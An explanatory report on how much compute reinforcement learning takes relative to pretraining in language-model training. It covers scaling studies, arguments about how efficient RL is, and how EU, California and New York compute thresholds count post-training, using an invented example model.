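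Lambert gives several reasons why RL at the leading companies takes more compute than one would expect from small academic runs. Tasks have become much longer. In one day of a Microsoft AI production run, the median rollout took 7 minutes for mathematics and science, but 93 minutes and 249 turns for software engineering. Many tasks also need another language model to grade the result. OpenAI also monitors its models' reasoning, which it says takes additional compute equal to about 20% of the inference compute being monitored.

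Better company-wide data may become available. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes compute allocation among the metrics it proposes making public. A company's allocation would still not give the ratio for any one model.

### Which figures can be compared

The DeepSeek figures in GPU-hours and cost form the best series because they come from one developer, cover all post-training and refer to the same family of base models. The ratio of post-training to pre-training rose from 0.2% for V3 to over 10% for V3.2, an increase of at least fiftyfold in a year. Most of the increase came at the start, with the first reasoning models. If R1-Zero's training is counted as part of R1's, the ratio had already reached 5.5% in January 2025 and took most of the year to double.

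Composer 2 and Composer 2.5 can be compared with each other because they share the same base model. Comparing them with DeepSeek is less useful, because Cursor counts continued pretraining as part of its own contribution, while DeepSeek counts it separately. Cursor also used a base that someone else had paid for, and a developer with a fixed budget for both stages might well choose a lower ratio of post-training to pretraining. Grok 4 is more relevant to how large developers train their own models, and it suggests that at least one had reached rough parity between the two stages by mid-2025, by some measure.

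Only two rows measure RL alone in FLOP, and the ratio of RL to pretraining compute fell between them, from 1.6% for GPT-3 with human feedback in 2022 to below 1% for R1-Zero in 2025. R1-Zero's RL took about twice as many operations as the 2022 run, but the pretraining of its base model, V3, took ten times as many as GPT-3's. All the evidence that RL has since caught up with pretraining comes from figures given in chip time, cost or no stated unit.

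## What the ratio does and does not tell a forecaster

A forecaster who knows a model's RL ratio can work out how much further the developer could scale RL before the total compute rises noticeably. If the ratio is r and the developer multiplies RL compute by m without changing pretraining, total training compute grows by a factor of

(1 + mr) / (1 + r)

For a tenfold increase in RL, this gives:

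| RL ratio before | RL ratio after | Growth in total training compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 1.01 times |
| 1% | 10% | 1.09 times |
| 10% | 100% | 1.8 times |
| 100% | 1,000% | 5.5 times |
| 1,000% | 10,000% | 9.2 times |

When RL uses 1% as much compute as pre-training, a tenfold increase in RL compute raises total training compute by 9%, but when the two stages use equal compute, the same increase multiplies the total by 5.5.

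RL compute can therefore grow much faster than a developer's total compute budget for a while, but its growth then has to slow. If a developer quadruples its total training compute every year and puts the whole increase into RL, starting with RL compute at 1% of pretraining compute, RL compute would grow 304-fold in the first year, 5-fold in the second and 4.2-fold in the third.

The slowdown comes earlier in chip time than in FLOP, because chips run less efficiently during RL. If utilisation in RL is a third of that in pretraining, an RL-to-pretraining ratio of 10% in FLOP is 30% in GPU-hours. Ten times as much RL would then multiply total FLOP by 1.8 but total GPU-hours by 3.1.

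In November 2025, the Oxford researcher Toby Ord applied this arithmetic to the leading companies in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* He estimated that RL compute had grown about a millionfold while total training costs had at most doubled. Once RL and pre-training use equal compute, another millionfold increase in RL would multiply the total by about 500,000. Ord thought OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were close to that equality, with perhaps one or two tenfold increases in RL left that would add little to total training costs.

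All of this concerns compute. A forecast of capability also needs an estimate of how much each additional step of RL improves the model.

### How performance rises with RL compute

Khatri and colleagues measured this for a fixed model. In most of their experiments, they trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with checkable answers and tracked its pass rate on 1,000 held-out problems from the same collection. A typical run used 80 GPUs, with 64 generating answers and 16 updating the model. The study took more than 400,000 GPU-hours. Tests of single design choices used about 4,000 GPU-hours each, comparisons of complete methods used 16,000, and the largest run used 100,000.

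They fitted an S-shaped curve to the pass rate R as a function of RL compute C:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the starting pass rate and A is the ceiling the curve approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half the attainable gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

For the 100,000-GPU-hour run, the fitted values were A = 0.645, C_mid = 10,909 GPU-hours and B = 1.70. The model had therefore made about 93% of its attainable gain halfway through the run and 98% by the end.

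An S-shaped curve forecast this run better than a power law, which researchers usually fit to pretraining results. Fitted to the data between 1,500 and 50,000 GPU-hours, the power law predicted an eventual pass rate of 100%. Starting the fit at 5,000 GPU-hours lowered the prediction to 74%. The S-shaped curve gave 64.5% from both starting points, and the run leveled off at about 65%.

The ceiling also depends on the method and the model. ScaleRL in the table is the combination of techniques that Khatri and colleagues recommend.

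| Training setup | Fitted ceiling (pass rate) |
|---|---|
| Earlier method, ordinary precision in the final layer | 0.52 |
| Earlier method, higher precision in the final layer | 0.61 |
| ScaleRL | 0.61 |
| ScaleRL with answers of up to about 32,000 tokens | 0.645 |
| ScaleRL with larger batches | 0.645 |
| ScaleRL on Llama 4 Scout, a larger mixture-of-experts model | 0.71 |

Three repeated runs suggested an error margin of about 0.02, so the smaller differences are only just meaningful. The gain from higher precision is well outside that margin, and it came from changing how the software computes one layer, not from more training. But the gain depended on the rest of the method, since reverting to ordinary precision within ScaleRL made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model.

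Short runs can be a poor guide to which method is best. According to the fitted curves, ScaleRL had made 79% of its attainable gain after 5,000 GPU-hours, while the version with longer answers, which eventually performed better, had made only 18%. Scout overtook the smaller model with a sixth as much RL compute. GPU-hours on different models don't represent equal amounts of arithmetic, but the comparison still shows how much the value of RL depends on the model it starts from.

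The curves describe training on one fixed set of problems, but a developer can add more. In *IsoCompute Playbook*, Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026) examined this saturation using three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters and about 120,000 hours on Nvidia's H200 chips. They varied the number of problems per batch, answers per problem and updates. The best number of answers per problem rose with the compute budget, but going beyond 512, even to 2,048, brought no further improvement. They argue that such a limit is to be expected when the base model and problem set are fixed. The next tenfold increase in RL compute may bring little improvement unless the developer also finds new problems or improves the base model.

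### The best split in a chess experiment

Finding the best split between pretraining and RL takes many complete training runs, which would be far too expensive with large language models. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* uses chess instead. The researchers pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on records of human games. They then ran RL on models of four sizes, from 20 million to 680 million parameters, starting from checkpoints with different amounts of pretraining, for 36 combinations in all. A short fine-tuning stage taught the models to write out possible continuations before choosing a move. In RL, the models solved puzzles and earned a reward only if every move was right.

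Models with a lower pretraining loss scored higher after the same amount of RL. The rank correlation between the two was 0.93 at small amounts of RL compute and 0.99 at large ones. Each tenfold increase in RL compute also helped more if the model had seen more pretraining tokens. The paper combines these findings in one formula:

score = f(L) + g(N, D) × log₁₀(C_RL / C_ref)

L is the pretraining loss, C_RL is the RL compute and C_ref is a fixed reference amount of RL compute. The function f is the score at the reference amount, and g is the number of points gained from each tenfold increase in RL compute.

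Under this formula, an additional FLOP of RL yields a gain of g / (C_RL × ln 10), which is inversely proportional to the RL compute already used. The best split is where an additional FLOP of pretraining yields the same gain. Pretraining also has diminishing returns, because the loss has a floor. In the chess fits, pretraining's returns fell faster than RL's, so the best split shifted towards RL as the compute budget grew.

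The researchers used the formula to score hypothetical training runs of up to 10^21 FLOP. The best RL share was about 20% at the budget where a 50-million-parameter model first became the best choice, and about 28% at the budget where a 680-million-parameter model did. If we ignore the small fine-tuning stage, these shares correspond to RL ratios of 25% and 39%.

The optimum is flat: a range of splits gives almost the same predicted score. The paper plots the splits that come within 0.001 and 0.005 of the best score, and both bands move upwards as compute grows. This is stronger evidence for the trend than for any particular percentage. The formula's typical error in predicting a run left out of the fit was 0.019, several times the larger margin. Some of that error would affect neighbouring splits equally and cancel out when comparing them, but 28% is still not a precise target.

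The answer also depends on how one measures success. The shares above are for solving a puzzle on the first attempt. When the models had 16 attempts, RL helped the larger ones very little, and more pretraining was often the better use of compute. RL seems to have done more to make the models choose good moves they could already find than to widen the range of puzzles they could solve. On hard puzzles, however, it sometimes made correct moves that had been very unlikely more likely, although it also reinforced wrong ones.

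To test the link outside chess, the researchers pretrained a 1-billion-parameter language model on up to 200 billion tokens, mostly mathematical text, and ran RL from intermediate checkpoints. Checkpoints with lower pretraining loss again scored higher after RL, and those pretrained for longer improved faster. The experiment supports the link between the two stages, but it used only one model size and did not search for the best split, so it does not show whether 20% or 28% applies to language.

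The trend is weak evidence about frontier models. A straight line through the two shares rises by about 7 percentage points for each tenfold increase in parameters and reaches about 50% at a trillion parameters, which would fit xAI's chart of roughly equal stages for Grok 4. But a trillion parameters is about 1,500 times the size of the largest chess model that went through RL. Even within the tested range, predictions were worst for the largest models. When the researchers left out all the 680-million-parameter runs and predicted them from the smaller models, the error was 0.048, about three times the error for any other size.

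Chess also differs from language in ways that affect the split. The models had a vocabulary of 81 tokens, and a program could check every move exactly. Their pretraining loss fell much faster with additional data than language models' does (a fitted exponent of 0.68, compared with about 0.28). The formula also treats every tenfold increase in RL as equally valuable, which cannot hold as scores approach a ceiling. The paper warns against using its numbers as predictions for language models.

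Theory also gives a reason to doubt that the best RL share keeps rising. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (Patel, Confavreux and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematical model of simplified pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and RL. In this model, the best RL share can rise over one range of budgets and fall over another, and it is larger when the fine-tuning data contains more errors. The model is far simpler than a transformer, so it can't settle which pattern holds at 10^26 FLOP, but it shows that a rising share is not a general rule.

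### Ord's case that RL is inefficient

*The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Ord, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) explains why RL might give poor returns. It compares how much information the model receives per token in pretraining and in RL. In pretraining, the model can learn something from every token. Specifying one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits. Late in training, when the model can already predict much of the text, each token still provides about 3 bits of new information.

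In RL with a simple pass-or-fail score, the model receives at most 1 bit for an entire answer. For a 10,000-token answer, that is 0.0001 bits per token, or 30,000 times less than in pretraining. For an agent that writes a million tokens before receiving a score, it is 3 million times less. Measured per FLOP, the gap is about a third larger because each rollout token takes more compute.

The score carries at most 1 bit, which it reaches when the model succeeds half the time. At a success rate of 90% it carries about 0.47 bits, and at 99% only about 0.08, because the result is rarely a surprise.

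Ord cautions that these numbers are upper limits on what a model could learn in each stage, that partial credit can provide more than 1 bit, and that much of the information in web text is useless. He suggests that RL has nevertheless worked so well because it teaches narrow skills deeply. If that is right, a higher score on a task that developers trained for would be weaker evidence of the model's other abilities than it was when most progress came from pretraining.

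The other part of the case uses charts that OpenAI published for its reasoning models. On AIME, a mathematics competition, using 100 times as much compute when answering (in effect, giving longer answers) raised o1's score from about 20% to 80%. Using 100 times as much compute for RL training raised it only from about 33% to 66%. Ord concludes that going from 20% to 80% through RL alone would take a 10,000-fold increase. The curve for o3 is roughly consistent with this, since a 10,000-fold increase raised the score from about 26% to 88%.

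Ord also argues that much of the apparent benefit of RL comes from longer answers. When Anthropic moved from Claude Sonnet 3.6 to its first reasoning model, Sonnet 3.7, the score at a fixed answer length rose only modestly. Letting the new model write answers about 30 times as long raised the score much more. The developer or its customers must pay for that extra length every time someone uses the model.

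Finally, Ord estimates how much RL compute would have to increase to match the gain from one GPT generation, which used to take about 100 times as much pretraining compute. Two earlier studies found that a hundredfold increase in training compute was worth about a thousandfold increase in inference compute. If RL needs twice as many tenfold increases as inference for the same gain, six instead of three, RL compute would have to increase a millionfold.

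### Bits, slopes and longer answers

How useful a bit is to the model depends on the information it carries. For example, in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) froze Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and used RL to adjust only 13 added numbers, which take up 26 bytes. The model reached 91% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 83% when they used supervised fine-tuning to adjust the same 13 numbers.

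They explain that supervised fine-tuning trains the model to copy every detail of the example answers, including wording irrelevant to solving the problem. The RL score carries far less information, but all of it concerns whether the answer was right. Their run produced about 90,000 answers (7,500 problems, four answers each, three passes), so the scores contained at most 90,000 bits, while the 13 trained parameters can store only 208 bits.

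The GSM8K result is a little hard to interpret because the paper gives the untrained model's score as 76% in one comparison and 88% in another. The average over six mathematics tests is more useful. It rose from 40.3% to 50.1% with 13 trained parameters and to 55.2% with full RL training, so the small update achieved about two-thirds of the full gain. Morris and colleagues note that Qwen may have seen similar problems in pretraining. An update of 208 bits cannot contain much mathematics, so most of the ability must already have been in the model. The result weakens the claim that few bits mean little improvement, but it fits Ord's suggestion that RL adds less breadth than pretraining.

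The information argument also does not explain the slopes in OpenAI's charts. If RL provided 30,000 times less information per FLOP throughout training, its curve on a logarithmic scale would shift sideways by a constant amount and keep the same slope. For the slope to be shallower, efficiency has to fall as training goes on. This could happen if answers get longer during training. If answer length grows in proportion to the number of updates, total compute grows with the square of that number, so 100 times the compute allows only 10 times the updates, which alone would halve the slope. If so, a developer could recover some efficiency by keeping answers short.

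The slope also varies across RL results. In the 100,000-hour run by Khatri and colleagues, the model went from 20% to 80% of its attainable gain between about 4,800 and 24,700 GPU-hours, a fivefold increase. Ord's figure for going from 20% to 80% on AIME is a 10,000-fold increase in compute. These percentages measure different things, a share of one model's attainable gain and an exam score, but a gap this large is still a reason not to treat either slope as a law.

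The millionfold estimate is particularly sensitive to the slope. It assumes that RL compute must grow by the cube of the 100-fold increase in pretraining, and 100³ is a million. If the exponent were 2, RL compute would need to grow 10,000-fold, and if it were 1.5, only 1,000-fold. There is too little public data to choose between these exponents with any confidence, so the estimate is better read as one possible outcome than as a limit on RL.

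The added expense of longer answers need not be permanent, because developers can use the answers as training data. A model uses a lot of compute on a hard problem, software keeps the answers that pass a check, and the developer fine-tunes the next model on them. DeepSeek did something similar when it used specialist models to generate training data for DeepSeek-V3.2. The method works best where answers are easy to check. The new model is cheaper to run only if it can solve the problem with fewer tokens, and a model trained on long answers may write long answers too.

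More RL can reduce the number of tokens a model needs to reach a given score. Ord reads OpenAI's charts as showing that o3 had about ten times as much RL as o1 and matched its scores with about a third of the tokens. A tenfold increase in RL adds 9r times the pretraining compute, where r is the starting ratio of RL to pretraining compute. If it cuts the compute used to serve users by two-thirds, the saving exceeds the added training compute once the older model would have used more than 13.5r times the pretraining compute in serving them. That threshold is 13.5% of pretraining compute at a starting ratio of 1%, but 13.5 times pretraining compute at a ratio of 100%, which only a very heavily used model would reach.

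The relationship between training and answer length has also changed since Ord wrote. Tillman (2026) argues in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* that early reasoning models such as o1 and R1 stopped benefiting from more tokens once their answers were about as long as the longest they had produced in training. Some newer models keep improving well past that point, though perhaps only in some domains. Where they do, developers can train on shorter tasks, where each score takes less compute, and still get gains from much longer answers when the model is used. A forecaster could not tell from the RL ratio or total training compute how far those gains extend.

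### Why equal compute can have unequal effects

An RL ratio of 100% does not mean that RL and pretraining contributed equally to the finished model. The value of RL depends on the pretraining before it, so there may be no clear way to divide the credit.

In a model built by Patel and colleagues, a learner makes a series of decisions and receives a reward only if all of them are correct. With six decisions and a 50% chance of getting each one right, it earns a reward in 1.6% of attempts. With a 90% chance, it earns a reward in 53% of attempts. The attempts take the same compute in both cases, but the better-prepared learner gets 34 times as many rewards to learn from.

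In the chess experiment, an additional FLOP improved the model equally in either stage when RL had 20% to 28% of the total compute, so an equal split isn't necessarily best. A large developer might sensibly give RL a higher share, for example because ordinary text contains few examples of the tool use it wants to teach. The ratio would then depend partly on which skills the developer wanted and partly on how efficiently each stage improves the model.

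The same amount of RL compute can also improve a model by very different amounts at different points in a run. In the largest experiment by Khatri and colleagues, going from 5,000 to 10,000 GPU-hours produced about a quarter of the attainable gain, while going from 50,000 to 100,000 produced about a twentieth, despite using ten times as many additional hours.

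## How to report post-training compute, and what the rules require

Developers can state the size of an RL stage in several legitimate ways, and the figures for a single run can differ by more than a factor of five. Laws that use compute thresholds also have their own counting rules, which can determine whether a model exceeds the threshold.

### Numerators and denominators

Example-1, an invented model, used 6.6 × 10^24 FLOP for pretraining, 0.33 × 10^24 for mid-training, 0.165 × 10^24 for supervised fine-tuning and 3.3 × 10^24 for RL.

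| Wording | Calculation (10^24 FLOP) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RL relative to pretraining (the RL ratio) | 3.3 / 6.6 | 50% |
| RL as a share of pretraining plus RL | 3.3 / 9.9 | 33% |
| RL as a share of all training stages (the RL share) | 3.3 / 10.4 | 32% |
| Everything after pretraining, relative to pretraining | 3.8 / 6.6 | 58% |
| RL as a share of the developer's own training, if another company pretrained the base | 3.3 / 3.8 | 87% |
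| RL relative to pretraining in GPU-hours, at 10% and 35% utilisation | | 175% |

The first two rows are the easiest to confuse. "RL was 50%" could mean that RL took half as much compute as pretraining or that it took as much as all the other stages together. To convert the RL ratio r into the RL share, a reader also needs q, the compute of the remaining stages divided by that of pretraining:

RL share = r / (1 + r + q)

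For Example-1, r is 0.5 and q is 0.075, which gives 32%.

Fine-tuning is a small part of Example-1's post-training compute, but in the 50-step run by Limozin and colleagues, it took twice as much compute as RL. A figure for all post-training in that run would therefore be three times the figure for RL alone.

The main compute column in Epoch AI's database gives a model's total training compute, including the pretraining of any base model, even one from another developer. A separate column gives fine-tuning compute. Epoch counts training as fine-tuning if the developer describes it that way or if it is clearly a separate phase that starts from a pretrained model. If Cursor's statement about Composer 2 referred to FLOP, an entry for that model would show a total of at least 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP and fine-tuning of at least 9 × 10^24 FLOP. Dividing the fine-tuning figure by the total gives 75%, which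 is equivalent to 300% of the base model's compute.

### What counts under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The provider, usually the company that develops the model and places it on the EU market, must then evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. The provider can argue that its model is not among the most advanced, but it must supply the evidence.

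The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how to count training compute. They are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can authoritatively interpret the AI Act, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them and has had the power to fine providers since August 2, 2026. The general rule is to count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities.

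| Counts towards 10^25 FLOP | Need not count |
|---|---|
| Pretraining, fine-tuning and anything else that directly contributes to parameter updates | Evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave) |
| Writing synthetic data that is not public, including samples the developer discards | Writing synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
| Training any existing weights that the developer merges into the model or starts from | Training a parent model used for distillation |
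| | Training reward models and value functions |
| | Exploratory research and failed experiments |
| | Recomputing activations to save memory |

If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts.

The guidelines do not explicitly mention RL rollouts, but the general rule and the rule on synthetic data both suggest that the compute for generating them counts along with the compute for updates, even for answers that the software drops before an update. However, the provider may leave out the compute for training critics.

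*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), an external study for the Commission's research centre, supports counting rollouts. It includes any computation that produces training inputs specific to the model's current state, and gives RL loops as an example. It would exclude compute used to generate reusable synthetic data, which the Commission counts if the data is private. It would also let developers skip detailed tracking of operations that together make up less than 20% of the total, but the guidelines have no such exemption. Its estimate that post-training took about 20% of DeepSeek-R1's compute is in line with the early estimate for R1-Zero that later proved far too high.

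Providers may count operations, work from chip time or use any other method, as long as they judge the result accurate to within 30% of the reported estimate. A model with an estimate of 7.7 × 10^24 FLOP could therefore already be at the threshold. Providers must document their assumptions and count every operation equally, whatever its number format.

The choice of method can change an estimate by more than the permitted error. Erben and colleagues compared 23 pairs of estimates and found that the two main methods differed by an average factor of about 1.4. They recommended reporting both estimates and using their geometric mean, which would typically be within about 18% of each. The pairs came from Epoch AI, and a developer with complete logs should be able to do better.

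The guidelines offer 6ND as an approximation for large dense models, where "large" means that the number of parameters is well above a twelfth of the context length. "Number of parameters" looks like a mistake for the model's width, since attention takes about as much compute as the weights when the context is twelve times the width. As written, the test excludes no models in practice, since one with 1 billion parameters would fail it only at contexts of around 12 billion tokens.

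The timing rules matter for RL because it comes late in training. A provider has to estimate the cumulative total before pretraining begins and notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has crossed the threshold or will cross it. If the first estimate is below the threshold, the provider must keep monitoring the total. The guidelines treat all later development by the same provider as part of the same model, even after release. A company that applies RL to one base model for 18 months, as OpenAI seems to have done with GPT-4o, would have to keep adding that compute to the total.

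### Companies that modify someone else's model

A company that modifies another company's model becomes a provider itself if the modification uses more than a third as much compute as the original training. Its duties then cover only the modification. If the original model carried systemic risk, the modified one does too.

For a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, the line is about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP. An RL run as large as R1-Zero's would reach roughly 1% of that. If Cursor's figure for Composer 2 refers to FLOP, its training would be far over the line, and the combined total of at least 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP would also exceed the systemic-risk threshold. If the figure refers to chip time or money, the total could be well below that threshold.

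If the company modifying a model neither knows the original training compute nor can estimate it, the limit becomes a third of 10^25 FLOP for a base model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for any other base. For a base that took 6 × 10^24 FLOP, this lowers the limit from 2 × 10^24 to 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a factor of 60. A developer that keeps its training compute secret can therefore create legal duties for companies that build on its model.

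For models without systemic risk, the guidelines define training compute more narrowly, as compute "directly contributing to parameter updates". It is unclear whether this covers rollout generation. If it doesn't cover generation, an RL run without a reference model would count at 6 FLOP per parameter per token instead of 8.

The 10^25 threshold has not changed since the Act was passed, although Erben and colleagues recommended raising it to 10^26 because the current threshold would capture too many older models. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, April 2026) reported that EU governments had also urged an update and that the Commission had not committed to one. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect in July, delayed the rules for high-risk systems, but the changes listed in Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) do not include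 a new threshold.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, applies to foundation models trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, so a developer cannot avoid the threshold by training in an integer format. The total includes the original training run and any later "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications", according to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). The definition does not specify which passes of an RL run to include or how to treat synthetic data, so a developer near the threshold has more room for interpretation than under the Commission's guidelines.

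New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. The governor signed the original version in December 2025 and an amended one in March 2026. The original covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in compute. The final version follows California's definition of a covered model, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Extra duties apply to "large frontier developers", which are now defined by revenue instead of compute, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

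The state threshold is ten times the EU's, and many leading models may fall between the two. Anthropic says that most of its 2026 Claude models took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including RL. If it counts compute the way the state laws do, those models would fall below the state threshold. A company is still a frontier developer if even one of its models is above the threshold.

### When RL carries a model over a threshold

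Example-1 has 55 billion active parameters. Its developer pretrained it on 20 trillion tokens, including 1 trillion tokens of private synthetic text. A model with 30 billion active parameters wrote 4 trillion tokens to produce that text, which took 0.24 × 10^24 FLOP. In RL, Example-1 generated 7.5 trillion rollout tokens:

8 FLOP per parameter per token × 55 × 10^9 parameters × 7.5 × 10^12 tokens = 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

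| What the estimate includes | Running total (10^24 FLOP) | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 6.6 | No |
| + mid-training and supervised fine-tuning | 7.1 | No |
| + writing the synthetic text | 7.3 | No |
| + RL updates | 9.8 | No |
| + RL generation | 10.6 | Yes |

On the full count, the model crosses the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP after about 6.1 trillion rollout tokens. Counting only the updates would keep it below the threshold. If the developer had planned this much RL from the start, it would have had to notify the Commission before pretraining. If it decided later to extend the RL run, the two-week notification period would start when it knew the total would pass 10^25 FLOP.

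If a second company had instead taken the pretrained model and done the rest of the training, its training would equal 58% of the original compute, or 45% if only RL updates count. Both figures are above a third, so the company would become a provider.

If every stage used ten times as much compute, the same pattern would appear at the American threshold. Pretraining would stay below it at 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP, but the later stages would bring the total above it, to 1.04 × 10^26 FLOP, even excluding the synthetic text.

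If the other stages are small, RL raises a model's total training compute above a threshold X when the RL ratio exceeds X/P − 1, where P is the pretraining compute. A model pretrained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP crosses 10^25 FLOP at an RL ratio of 11%, and one pretrained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP crosses it at 100%.

### The final run and the research behind it

None of these totals measures all the compute used to develop the model. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that the final runs of released models made up 9.6% of research and development compute spending at OpenAI, 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. A final run includes both pretraining and post-training, and each base model is counted only once.

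The denominators for MiniMax and Z.ai come from their stock-market listing documents, which show $141 million and $216 million of R&D compute spending over a year. The denominator for OpenAI is an earlier estimate of $5 billion for 2024. For the numerators, Denain and Wu took models released about one quarter after each spending period, since companies pay for the compute before release. They converted each model's FLOP into GPU-hours, priced each hour at $1.50 to $3.00, and ran 50,000 simulations with different prices and utilisation rates.

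The results depend heavily on a few inputs. The video model Hailuo 02 accounts for about 40% of MiniMax's estimated training compute, and estimates of the model's cost range from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%, but that figure is too low because the denominator still includes research spending on Hailuo. Z.ai's total covers only compute services bought from others, so counting any research run on its own hardware would lower its share.

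RL utilisation is another weak point, because the main text gives a range of 5–20% and the appendix gives 1–10%. If we take the geometric midpoint of each range, the same RL run would need about three times as much GPU time with the appendix's figure. R1-Zero's estimated utilisation fits the appendix's range better.

The percentages are also shares of spending. Research chips spend more time idle between experiments, so final runs probably make up a larger share of the operations than of the spending. Denain and Wu also count synthetic data generation as research, whereas the EU guidelines add it to the model's total if the data is private. A reader therefore cannot multiply a compute total calculated for legal purposes by ten to estimate a company's research compute.

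### A reporting template

Erben and colleagues list the records a regulator would need to check an estimate, including the chips used in each phase, their utilisation, the training time, the architecture and the assumptions behind the method. The template below adds the details needed for RL.

| Item | Example-1 |
|---|---|
| Parameters | 55 billion active, 900 billion total |
| Base model | Pretrained by the same developer |
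| Training tokens, counting repeats | Pretraining 20 trillion, mid-training 1 trillion, supervised fine-tuning 0.5 trillion |
| Rollout tokens | 7.5 trillion, including prompts and tool output, all used in one update pass |
| RL passes counted | Generation (2N) and update (6N); no reference model, critic or judge |
| Private synthetic text | 4 trillion tokens written by a model with 30 billion active parameters, 1 trillion used |
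| Compute (10^24 FLOP) | Pretraining 6.6, mid-training 0.33, fine-tuning 0.17, RL 3.3, synthetic text 0.24; total 10.6 |
| RL ratio and RL share | 50% of pretraining; 32% of all training stages, without the synthetic text |
| GPU-hours (H100) | Pretraining 5.3 million, mid-training 0.26 million, fine-tuning 0.13 million, RL 9.3 million, synthetic text 0.67 million |
| Number format and utilisation | 16-bit (BF16); 35% in pretraining, mid-training and fine-tuning, 10% in RL and synthetic text |
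| Left out | Attention's comparisons between tokens, recomputed activations, evaluations, research runs |
| Uncertainty | 5% for pretraining, mid-training and fine-tuning, 20% for RL, 30% for synthetic text; total between 9.5 and 11.7 × 10^24 FLOP if all errors run the same way |

A developer that wants to keep its model's size secret could publish only the token counts and the RL passes, which are enough to calculate the RL ratio.
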